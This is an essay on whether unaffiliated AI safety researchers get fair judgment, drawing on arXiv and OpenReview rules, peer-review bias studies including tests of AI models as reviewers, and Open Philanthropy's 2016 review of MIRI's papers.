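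AI has made it harder to give work by strangers a proper reading. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reports in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day submit posts about an "emergent, recursive" process they believe they have discovered while talking to a chatbot. Most of the posts look AI-generated. Reading them properly, at ten minutes each, would take 100 to 200 minutes a day. The moderators reject such posts, and they are right to use shortcuts. But a good idea from an unknown person now arrives among these posts, and a doctorate or a recommendation is an easy way to get it noticed.

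Outsiders who can't do the reading have to rely on the judgment of people who can, and may be unable to tell whether those people are any good. A group that promotes its members strictly on merit can look exactly like a clique whose members praise each other, and both will say that critics don't understand the subject.

Safety researchers sometimes compare their position with that of string theorists, physicists whose theory might unify gravity with the other forces. By the 2000s string theorists were judging each other's papers by standards that few others could follow, and no feasible experiment could show whether the theory was right. In 2006 Peter Woit and Lee Smolin published popular books calling it a failure. Mathematicians had proved many of the field's conjectures, but the critics replied that this only showed string theorists were good at mathematics. People trained in physics still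 disagree about whether the field lost prestige because outsiders misjudged it or because its own experts became disappointed.

Claims about superintelligent AI are hard to check, and success in a neighboring field doesn't settle them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both have outstanding records in AI research and hold opposite views on whether AI could cause human extinction, so at least one of them is badly wrong. One proposal in the field is a club of strong alignment researchers whose members would scrutinize applicants closely and reject 99% of them. The club might choose very well, but outsiders would have no way of knowing, so they would still be trusting authorities, though not academic ones.

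The judges may also come to reward agreement. If research counts as good when prominent researchers like it, the easiest way to become prominent is to do the research they already like and share their beliefs. Some alignment researchers think this happened in their field. In *Naive meritocracy and the meanings of myth*, Reagle (2017) describes a similar criticism of hackers and other "geeks", who have long called their communities meritocratic. Feminists within those communities argue that self-described meritocracies admit more people like their existing members and favor incidental attributes. Reagle agrees that claims of meritocracy are often unfounded, but still thinks the ideal is worth having.

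LessWrong users raised both problems in a 2023 discussion, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. A software developer wrote that many of the AI posts were too technical to follow and might be either a new science or "crackpottery". The developer also wondered whether some readers vote for posts they can't evaluate because the subject seems important. Others complained of groupthink, or said that weak posts on AI could get high scores too easily. Some users strongly defended the site, including one who had worked in academia and thought LessWrong far better. People who answer a request for feedback aren't a representative sample, and their comments don't show how often votes go wrong. But a post's score is of little use to an outsider if the voters can't follow the post either.

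Hiding authors' names would help with some of this. One suggestion is to hold competitions in which judges compare two anonymous alignment proposals point by point. Judges couldn't knowingly favor their friends, but they could still favor ideas they already believed. They would also lose any information the names provided. In the invented example, a judge who sees only test results knows that 16 of the 24 people who pass are capable, or 67%, but can't tell who belongs to the 86% group and who to the 50% group.

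### Checking claims against a written standard

Another way to deal with opaque judges is to write down what they should check, so that other people can repeat the check. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles for this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie cites Merton's universalism and sums it up as "method over authority".

The code concerns the research record: the paper, its data and source code, and the documents that show how the authors reached their result. Authors should publish their plans and materials, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. They should also try to break their own results, have others test major claims, and keep a list of what remains uncertain. If releasing something would be dangerous, they can delay it or share it privately with vetted researchers,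 provided they record why. The aim is to let independent people reconstruct and challenge a claim. Navaie doesn't promise that a system studied this way will be safe.

For each principle, a reader gives a paper 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it meets the standard. Readers may use only the paper, its appendices and the material it links to. They can't give credit for the author's reputation, and they can't count a promise that data are "available on request" unless the paper explains how to get them. A well-known laboratory and someone with no institution should therefore get the same score for the same record. Authors must still disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and any special access to models, because these affect how far others can trust or repeat the result.

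The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work needs only clearly labeled conjectures, a basic list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure needs, among other things, independent replication or an attempt by outsiders to refute it. Claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy must meet all eight principles. Many forum posts would probably count as exploratory, so their authors could comply with little effort.

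Navaie also ran a pilot study of how often alignment papers already follow such practices. It covered ten papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and other safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties in some depth. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the marker for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

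Ten papers is a very small sample. If none of *n* randomly chosen papers has some feature, the Wilson method, which Navaie uses, gives a 95% interval for the true share that runs from zero to

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For ten papers, the upper end of the interval is 27.8%, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers citing independent verification, but not with most of them doing so. If the planned full study of at least 30 papers also found none, the upper end would fall to about 11%. The interval accounts only for chance in choosing the papers, not for mistakes in reading them, and Navaie did all the reading.

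The measure probably makes the field look worse than it is. Other teams usually try to replicate a result after publication, so a new paper can seldom cite a replication of its central claim. Some of the ten may have passed outside checks later. The pilot also didn't compare authors with and without doctorates or university posts, so it gives no reason to think that either group checks its work better. It does suggest that readers shouldn't assume a paper has been independently verified just because it looks professional.

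Navaie tested the scoring system separately on eight influential papers. A second person scored three of them and agreed with the first scorer on 83% of the 24 scores. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that strangers would agree. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the reported averages are 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 means strong internal checks with no outside test, so these averages still fit the pilot's finding fairly well.

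The code could help or hurt researchers without institutions. Navaie hopes open records will make it easier for outsiders to examine other people's work and contribute their own. But someone living on a grant like Bloom's $25,000 could hardly pay another team to attack a result, while a large company could. Navaie recognizes that the extra work might entrench well-funded groups, and recommends bounties for replication, free computing and shared testing tools. Funders would also set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Without that support, a standard meant to judge work regardless of its author could favor authors with more money.

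A written standard also doesn't measure whether an idea is important. A trivial result with carefully documented code could outscore a rough paper that opens up a new line of research. Navaie concedes that the scores measure visible practices, which may not match quality, and that nobody has yet tested whether papers with higher scores hold up better. Funders would still need someone with good judgment to choose between two well-documented projects, just as they would to choose between two applicants with doctorates.

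### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Supporters of credentials and supporters of the merit norm disagree partly about how people and institutions behave, which evidence can settle, such as whether reviewers treat unknown authors fairly. If reviewers mark down good papers from people without institutions, telling those people to prove themselves through peer review gives them a harder test than professors face. An accepted paper from one of them would also be stronger evidence of ability than the same paper from a professor.

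The two sides also disagree about how well work by researchers without academic posts holds up when academic experts examine it closely. If it usually holds up, a rule excluding these researchers would be hard to defend, but judging the work alone would do little for them if most of their papers failed.

The value of a credential also depends on what employers and governments can check themselves. An employer who can watch an applicant run experiments for a week has much less use for a diploma than an official who has only a report to read.

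## Whether preprint servers and peer reviewers disadvantage unaffiliated authors

For an author without an institution, submitting a paper can be harder than getting it through academic review. The main websites for AI papers are arXiv, where researchers post preprints, and OpenReview, where many conferences collect submissions and reviews. Both verify new authors' identities without requiring a doctorate, but an email address from a university, company or research institute has long made entry easier. A physicist with a PhD and a personal email address therefore faces much the same obstacles as a self-taught programmer.

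### How arXiv lets new authors in

In the 1980s, leading physics institutes mailed their preprints only to friends, as Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). Harvard might send one copy to Princeton or Berkeley and none to many other universities. arXiv ended this in 1991 by letting anyone read the papers, but it still controls who can post them.

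arXiv's main control is endorsement, in which an established arXiv author vouches for someone new to a subject area. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's help page for mathematicians, the new author starts a submission and chooses a category, and arXiv emails back a link to forward to a possible endorser. The author can find one by looking up related papers on arXiv, checking which of their authors can endorse, and writing to one of them, perhaps with a draft attached. One endorsement is enough, but only for that category. arXiv asks people not to email many endorsers at once or keep asking the same one.

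arXiv endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years ago. Endorsement is much less demanding than peer review, since endorsers don't have to check that the new author's work is correct. arXiv tells them to endorse only people they know or whose paper they have seen, and to refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or the work has no connection to current research.

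Unaffiliated authors can have difficulty finding someone willing to endorse them on arXiv. arXiv recommends an endorser whom the author knows personally, and suggests that graduate students ask their thesis adviser. A person working alone may have to write to strangers. At least one astronomer turns down every request because there are too many to sort through. Another established author asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding. It is unknown how often requests to strangers succeed, so these cases show only that the answer can depend on whom the author asks.

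An endorsed author still has to get past arXiv's moderators, who are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. arXiv requires a doctorate or its equivalent only of these moderators, not of authors. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors "get a closer look". A moderator typically glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. Moderators put a smaller number of papers on hold, for instance because they belong in another category or fall outside arXiv's scope.

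Moderators look more closely at new authors, whether they are professors or independent researchers, and both can presumably escape this scrutiny by posting a few sound papers. But moderators know more about an author they recognize than about a stranger. Authors can appeal a rejection, though arXiv may first require a conventional journal to accept the paper, and it gives no feedback with its final decision.

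### What changed in January 2026

For years, arXiv automatically endorsed most first-time authors who had an email address from a known academic institution or research facility. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that on 21 January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. People who had already posted in the same section of arXiv didn't need one.

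Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, attributed the rule to a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. He said it was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. Evidently, an institutional address was no longer a reliable sign that a submitter could write a paper.

The people who lost something were newcomers with institutional addresses:

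| Author | Before 21 January 2026 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| New to arXiv, with a recognized institutional email | Usually endorsed automatically | Needs an endorser |
| New to arXiv, without one | Needs an endorser | Needs an endorser |
| Has already posted in the same section | No new endorsement | No new endorsement |

The change took away first-year doctoral students' automatic right to post, which independent researchers never had, so arXiv's formal rules now treat newcomers more equally. Doctoral students probably still have an easier time because they have an adviser and many possible endorsers in their department. An independent researcher in a fellowship such as MATS may find it nearly as easy, because a mentor who publishes on arXiv can endorse the work or submit it as a co-author.

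Mathematics still has a rule that separates authors by affiliation. According to *Math Endorsement*, authors can get automatic endorsement only if they both have an institutional email address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. Suppose two students write a paper with a professor, who posts it, and both claim authorship. One then leaves the university and keeps only a personal address. Only the student who stayed can qualify automatically for the next paper, although both have the same publication record. The rule affects few people in AI safety, since most of the field's papers are in computer science, but it could matter to those who work on mathematical theories of alignment.

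Some independent researchers object to endorsement altogether. *Open Letter* (2026) describes a formal complaint that one of them sent to arXiv in January 2026, with six questions about how arXiv governs endorsement. The letter proposes that arXiv let unendorsed authors submit papers provisionally and have its own staff review them. The writer also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and says arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side of the dispute. Under its proposal, authors would not need to know an endorser, but arXiv's staff would take over the work of reading strangers' papers from thousands of endorsers.

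arXiv has little room for more work. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five submissions. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research faster. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting every author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. That limit hardly affects someone trying to post a first paper. It mostly restrains people who publish a great deal, and they are more likely to have a laboratory behind them.

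### Surveys and position papers

Another arXiv rule depends more on the type of paper than on its author. Since October 2025, the computer science section has accepted survey articles (which review existing research) and position papers (which argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors can still post ordinary research papers before review.

This applies to professors too, but it probably affects AI safety more than most of computer science. Much of the field's early work consisted of arguments about what advanced AI might do, without experiments. An author could once post a paper making such an argument after finding an endorser. Now a moderator may classify it as a position paper and require the author to go through a conference first. Someone who has to show a funder results within six months, as Bloom did in 2023, may not have time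 for that.

The rule may still suit some unaffiliated authors. Endorsers and moderators see who wrote a paper, whereas reviewers at a double-blind conference don't. An unknown author with a very good argument would wait longer for a judgment, but it would depend mostly on the text, whereas the quicker one depends partly on acquaintance. The rule mainly hurts authors whose work is useful but unlikely to pass review, such as a newcomer who writes a plain summary of a new area for other newcomers.

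### Opening an OpenReview account

Conferences that use OpenReview require every author of a submitted paper to have an account there. *Signing up for OpenReview*, the site's guide, tells people to register with an email address from their university, company or organization. If OpenReview lists the institution, the account can become active immediately. Someone who uses a public email service may wait up to two weeks while staff check the profile. An employee of a new nonprofit that isn't listed can ask OpenReview to add it.

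A researcher with no institution can choose "Independent Researcher" as a current position on OpenReview. But OpenReview rejects profiles that list nothing else, as it explains in *I am an Independent Researcher, how do I sign up?*. The profile must also include another institution from the person's career or education history. A bachelor's degree or a former job is therefore enough, without a doctorate or a past university post. The rule is awkward mainly for people who have neither studied nor worked anywhere they can name, such as a self-taught teenager. OpenReview also tells applicants not to present an old job as their current one, since this may delay the profile check.

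According to *Expediting Profile Activation*, applicants without an institutional email address can get their profiles activated faster by completing them and linking to a homepage that shows their email and career details. The homepage can be a personal website, a Google Scholar profile or a page on GitHub, where programmers share code, but not a social media account under a screen name. Some people who write on forums are known publicly only by a pseudonym, which wouldn't qualify, though they could set up a page under their real names.

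OpenReview has reason to be careful, because dishonest researchers have created fake reviewer profiles so that they or their friends could review each other's papers. In 94 known cases, every fake profile had a verified email address, so a working address doesn't prove who is using it. A two-week wait is tolerable for an author who plans ahead, but one who opens an account ten days before a deadline could miss the conference and have to wait months for the next.

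### Experiments that hide authors' names

Once a paper is in review, its author's affiliation can matter only if reviewers know or guess it. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to randomly assign whether reviewers see authors' names. Rebecca Blank did this at the *American Economic Review* in a study published in 1991. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her finding that authors from top-ranked institutions had significantly lower acceptance rates under double-blind review than under single-blind review.

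Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin brought the method to computer science at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see who had written each paper, and had both groups assess the same submissions. The reviewers who saw names were more favorable to papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and companies. Because both groups judged the same papers, differences in paper quality can't explain this result.

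These experiments give the best evidence that human reviewers respond to prestige, but they don't show how much prestige matters at today's AI conferences, which are far larger and mostly double-blind. They also compare the top of the profession with everyone else, so they can't tell us whether reviewers treat researchers from an ordinary state university better than those with no university.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a comparison closer to AI safety, moved from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. Mengyi Sun, Jainabou Barry Danfa and Misha Teplitskiy found that the most prestigious authors received lower scores after the switch. But many of their papers had been well above the acceptance threshold, so few decisions changed. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because the papers and reviewers also changed from year to year.

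Double-blind review protects authors only as long as reviewers can't work out who they are. Senior researchers are often recognizable from their topics, methods and self-citations. Unknown authors are much harder to identify, so imperfect blinding can restore some of the advantage that well-known researchers have. Preprints make identification even easier, since a reviewer can find the authors by searching for the title.

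### What 18,000 ICLR submissions show

In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those preprints to study who would gain if names became visible in peer review. Some researchers had called for open review after a software fault at OpenReview in November 2025 exposed the identities of authors and reviewers at several conferences. Zhao and colleagues collected the ICLR 2026 submissions, of which 18,906 went to reviewers.

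ICLR didn't show reviewers the authors' names, but a reviewer could have looked up a paper that was already on arXiv, so the researchers divided the papers by when they first appeared there. They called a paper open in practice if its preprint appeared before reviewing opened on 10 October 2025, and blind if no preprint appeared before ICLR announced its decisions in late January. They classed papers that appeared in between as ambiguous and set them aside. Of the 13,726 papers with a final decision, 5,189 were open, 6,700 were blind and 1,837 were ambiguous.

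They then sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers. Universities in the world's top ten were in tier 1, and those ranked below 1,000 or not at all were in tier 10. For each group of papers, they calculated how much the average rating rose with each step up in tier. Reviewers rated papers from 0 to 10, using even numbers only.

Better institutions might simply produce better papers, so a rising line isn't evidence of bias. Zhao and colleagues write the expected rating of a paper by an author with reputation $\pi$ as

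$$E[\text{rating}] = \bar{q}(\pi) + \gamma \times \begin{cases} \bar{\pi} & \text{if names are hidden} \\ \pi & \text{if names are visible} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{q}(\pi)$ is the average quality of papers by authors with that reputation, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average reputation of all authors, and $\gamma$ is the weight reviewers give to reputation. Reviewers treat everybody as an average author when names are hidden, but when names are visible, an author gains $\gamma(\pi - \bar{\pi})$, which is positive for above-average reputations and negative for below-average ones. If quality rises with reputation equally in both groups, subtracting the slope under blind review from the slope under open review leaves $\gamma$.

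A paper usually has several authors, so the researchers calculated the slopes in three ways:

| Whose institution they used | Blind slope per tier | Open slope per tier | Difference | Difference over nine steps | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Author at the most prestigious institution | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

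There are nine steps between tier 10 and tier 1. Using the average of all authors, the top tier is ahead by 9 × 0.050 = 0.45 points among blind papers and by 9 × 0.071 = 0.64 points among open ones. Visible names might explain the difference between these gaps, which is about 0.19 points. Ratings go up in steps of two, so this is roughly what would happen if one review in ten were a single step higher. The effect is small even between the two ends of the scale, and most authors are nearer the middle.

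The result for first authors isn't statistically significant. If names made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about three times in ten. For the average of all authors, the chance is about one in 125. The remaining result is borderline. Because the researchers ran three tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 can be divided by three to give 0.017, and only the average-author result meets that stricter threshold. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, so the weak first-author result is mildly good news for a newcomer writing with established colleagues.

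Small differences in ratings can still decide a paper's fate near the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues found that among open papers, ranked by the most prestigious author's institution, moving up a tier raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. It raised the chance of reaching a rating of 2 by only 0.2 points, and of reaching a 7 by only 0.3. These numbers include real differences in quality as well as any bias, but the pattern makes sense because an institution's reputation should matter least for papers that are clearly terrible or clearly excellent.

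The 0.45-point gap among blind papers is more than twice the 0.19 points that visible names might add. Some of the gap could come from reviewers guessing who wrote the papers, but much of it probably reflects better funding, more computing power and more colleagues to read drafts. If so, finding collaborators would raise an unaffiliated author's ratings more than hiding their name would.

### Whether visible names caused the difference

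Authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do tend to come from better-known institutions. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of universities, the average world ranking was 343 for open papers and 427 for blind ones. If leading laboratories also post their strongest papers early and hold back weaker ones, the slope for open papers would be steeper even if no reviewer looked up a name. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound on the effect of reputation.

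But the true effect of showing reviewers the names could also be larger than estimated. A preprint only makes it possible to find the authors, and a reviewer who follows the rules won't try. Some reviewers of papers without preprints will also recognize a famous group's work. Both make papers with and without preprints more alike than openly and blindly reviewed papers would be. The figure of 0.19 is therefore better evidence about how ICLR works now, with optional preprints, than about what would happen if it printed authors' names on submissions.

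*Estimating the causal effect of early arXiving on paper acceptance* (2023), an earlier analysis of five years of ICLR papers, found that posting a preprint early had only a small effect on acceptance, and that the effect was similar for authors with different reputations. Zhao and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat preprints as a harmless way to divide the papers. The finding also challenges their conclusion, because if reviewers reward reputation when they can discover it, early posting should help famous authors more than unknown ones. The two findings may be compatible, since a 0.19-point shift in ratings might change few decisions. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the 2026 result alone.

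An author with no reputation has to choose whether to post a preprint before or after review. If the formula above is right, being identifiable would lower the score of someone four tiers below the average by about 0.08 points. That is tiny compared with the benefits of a preprint in a field where, as Hobbhahn says, interested people have often read a paper before any conference accepts it. Waiting would make sense mainly for an author who expects a borderline decision and doesn't need early readers.

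### AI reviewers and prestige

Evidence from human reviewers can't fully separate an author's reputation from a paper's quality, so Zhao and colleagues also gave papers to AI models, which can review the same paper repeatedly under different descriptions of its author. They used 600 ICLR submissions and five recent models, three Claude models from Anthropic and two GPT models from OpenAI. Each model rated each paper once with no information about the author and three times with a description. The descriptions ranged from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations". None of them used a real name.

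All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol, four of the five, scored the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the description changed from the lowest to the highest. Claude Opus 5 scored it 0.5 points higher. The text of the paper never changed, so its quality can't explain the rise.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Averaged over all five models, the gap was 0.32 to 0.39 points when the researchers varied how much of a paper they gave the models, and 0.18 to 0.21 when they varied the instructions. Both comparisons include the setup with the abstract, introduction and fullest instructions, but its reported gap is 0.32 in the first and 0.18 in the second. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

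These models are also imperfect substitutes for people. Their ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with those of the human reviewers and bunched toward the middle of the scale. Papers that people rated 2.7 on average got between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models. A line announcing 100,000 citations is also much more conspicuous than a name that a human reviewer may not recognize. The test shows that AI reviewers can respond to status, but it is only modest evidence that human reviewers at ICLR did.

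Howell and colleagues ran a larger test on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, using a method that economists use to detect discrimination in hiring. They took ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and replaced the real authors with invented ones. Each invented author had one of 40 names and worked at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The model acted first as an editor and then as a specialist reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses.

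Papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field. The effect on the model's recommendations to reject was smaller, and mostly not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The exception was a further penalty for women at those universities, which remained significant. Naming an author at all cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. An author at an obscure university might therefore do worse than one at Harvard but no worse than an anonymous one.

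Removing names from a paper may not hide its author from an AI reviewer. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data included preprints or news coverage. Newer models have been trained on more text. When human reviewers paste submissions into a chatbot, double-blind rules may protect little-known authors less than they appear to, because a model is more likely to recognize well-publicized work from a famous group than an unknown author's first paper.

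### Prestige and having no institution

All of these studies compare more and less prestigious authors, but none treats authors without an institution as a separate group. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, even the lowest-status author worked at a real university. The lowest-status description in the ICLR experiment included a short publication record but no employer. These results don't show whether reviewers would judge "Independent Researcher" more harshly than a little-known university or be curious about it.

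The way Zhao and colleagues ranked institutions makes their study especially hard to apply to AI safety. They had Claude Opus 5 assign companies to tiers by their strength in AI research, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the top. Companies that the model didn't recognize went into tier 8 or 9 by default. A small safety company could be placed there just because it was new, however good its research. Hospitals, government agencies, national laboratories and institutions the model couldn't identify received no tier. That would leave out the UK AI Security Institute, where Bloom now works, and probably anyone who listed no institution.

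About 10% of the author entries had no tier for these reasons. Excluding them matters little in a study of prestige across machine learning, but they may include many of the people whose treatment is in dispute here. Their papers can still count if a co-author has a tier, but the paper's reputation then comes from the co-author. A paper by an unaffiliated person and a Berkeley professor could therefore appear in the data as a success for Berkeley.

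None of the studies tests the effect of lacking a doctorate either. Machine learning papers normally give authors' names and affiliations but not their degrees, so a reviewer who knows who wrote a paper may still not know whether the author has a PhD. If reviewers favor prestigious affiliations, that helps Olah at Anthropic but would not have helped Byrnes while he worked independently.

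## What academic experts have said about work from outside academia

Average review scores can reveal a bias, but written reviews explain why a reviewer disliked a particular paper. Two sets of written reviews are public for work by researchers outside universities. One covers mathematical papers from MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. The other covers a philosophy paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director. Most of these authors worked for an institution other than a university, so the reviews are weak evidence of how experts treat independent researchers.

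### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. It found MIRI's research hard to judge because it didn't always fall within an academic subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess it. So it asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff. All five came from the Agent Foundations program, which studies how an ideal reasoner would think about mathematics, including its own computations.

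Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah) reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Olah, one of these expert reviewers, has no degree. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", wasn't written up yet, so only Christiano and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

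Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more, which fits Gleave's argument that mentoring matters. But the comparison comes from a summary of the advisers' conversation, and the sample wasn't meant to represent MIRI's senior staff.

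The advisers generally didn't think that solving the problems in MIRI's research program was crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Better proofs wouldn't have changed their judgment, because it was about MIRI's choice of problems.

### What the reviewers objected to

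Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews, none of which mentions a missing degree or university post.

The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about programs that check proofs about other programs like themselves. A program that rewrites itself might need to prove that its next version is sound, and that version would have to do the same for its successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the simplest approach, because a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar instead used a series of increasingly strong assumptions. If a statement follows in the inner system from assuming that *n* infinite sets of a certain enormous size exist, it is true in the outer system provided that *n* + 1 of them exist. Each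 round of checking uses up one of the assumed sets, so a program can support only as many generations as the number of sets it starts with.

The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this in a general-purpose theorem prover, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also called the paper exceptionally well written. The main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on an actual self-updating program. The two advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that real AI systems would reason by proving theorems. One thought it about as promising for safety as other proposals, and the other thought it less promising than usual.

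Outside reviewers were less enthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence*, a paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π, so it seems sensible to estimate a one-in-ten chance that it is 7. But ordinary probability theory requires a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is fixed. The paper defines a weaker standard for such estimates and gives an algorithm that meets it.

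One reviewer, a professor, thought the theorems seemed correct but couldn't see why anyone should want the particular properties chosen. The professor also pointed out that the algorithm's running time is double-exponential. If it took exactly 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> steps on a computer doing a billion steps a second, *n* = 5 would take about four seconds and *n* = 6 nearly 600 years. Someone who stopped it early would probably have no way to tell how close the current estimate was to the final one. The second reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought others might disagree. This reviewer wanted concrete examples in which the algorithm did better than earlier methods.

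The first reviewer also made the remark closest to an objection to the researchers themselves. After looking at two or three other MIRI papers, "not very carefully", the reviewer called the researchers smart but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities". This was a complaint about their taste in problems, and the reviewer told readers to take part of it with a huge grain of salt. The technical objections don't depend on it. Still, the reviewer knew the paper came from MIRI, and nobody tested whether another professor would have judged it differently with a famous university's name on it.

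A paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor on learning from delayed answers received the harshest reviews. A forecaster chooses among several experts' predictions and tries to do nearly as well as the best expert, but learns each outcome only later. In one reviewer's example, the delay for the *n*th prediction is about *e*<sup>*n*</sup> steps, so after a million steps the forecaster has seen only 13 outcomes, far too few to decide which expert to trust. The three researchers therefore assumed that one of the experts was making the best possible predictions, and proved that their algorithm would eventually match that expert.

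The same reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depended on. For example, the authors had treated a random quantity as fixed. The reviewer suspected that the argument could be repaired with considerable effort. The second reviewer complained of "hand-waving". These objections concern the mathematics and would apply to a professor's paper too.

The two reviewers disagreed about how hard the work was and how much of it was new. The first thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The second thought any competent graduate student with enough mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The second reviewer knew of no other paper on unlimited delays, but the first cited two that already covered them.

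### MIRI's forecasts and reply

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published his forecasts alongside his replies. He had sorted the possible outside reactions into good, "meh" and bad:

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking proofs | 10% | 65% | 25% | Very favorable outside review |
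| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic outside reviews |
| Delayed answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two critical outside reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |

Soares correctly expected a lukewarm response to *Inductive Coherence*, but he gave the paper that impressed its reviewer only a 10% chance of a good reception. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer found gaps in a proof.

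MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, an unenthusiastic review is weak evidence by Goldman's formula. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made progress and 95% of the time if it hadn't. (The 80% matches Soares's forecast for *Inductive Coherence*, but the 95% is invented.) One unimpressed review would then multiply the odds of progress by 80/95, or about 0.84, lowering them by only about a sixth. This argument doesn't excuse a gap in a proof, because a reader can check for one without sharing MIRI's view of what matters.

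In his reply, Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that the proof in the delayed-answers paper was "a bit lax". Taylor posted clarifications to fill the gaps. Soares also agreed with nearly all of the second reviewer's comments on that paper, including that the algorithm was easy to come up with.

Soares resisted the criticism about speed, saying that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. Because the best existing theories of ideal learning describe procedures that no computer could carry out, he considered a procedure that a computer could finish in principle, however slowly, to be progress. The professor wanted to help a reasoner with limited time, while MIRI wanted to know what good reasoning would look like before considering time limits. The professor's claims about running times, even if all correct, don't settle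 which side is right.

One reviewer also seems to have missed part of the delayed-answers paper. The reviewer asked why the authors hadn't used a simple, standard method of giving more weight to experts with better records. Soares replied that they had constructed an example to show that this method fails, and had explained why an obvious fix fails too. The reviewer also complained that the authors used unfamiliar notation instead of the field's own framework. Soares conceded that their notation was stranger than it needed to be, because they weren't "natives to this subfield". Poor presentation may therefore have led the reviewer to misunderstand the paper's substance.

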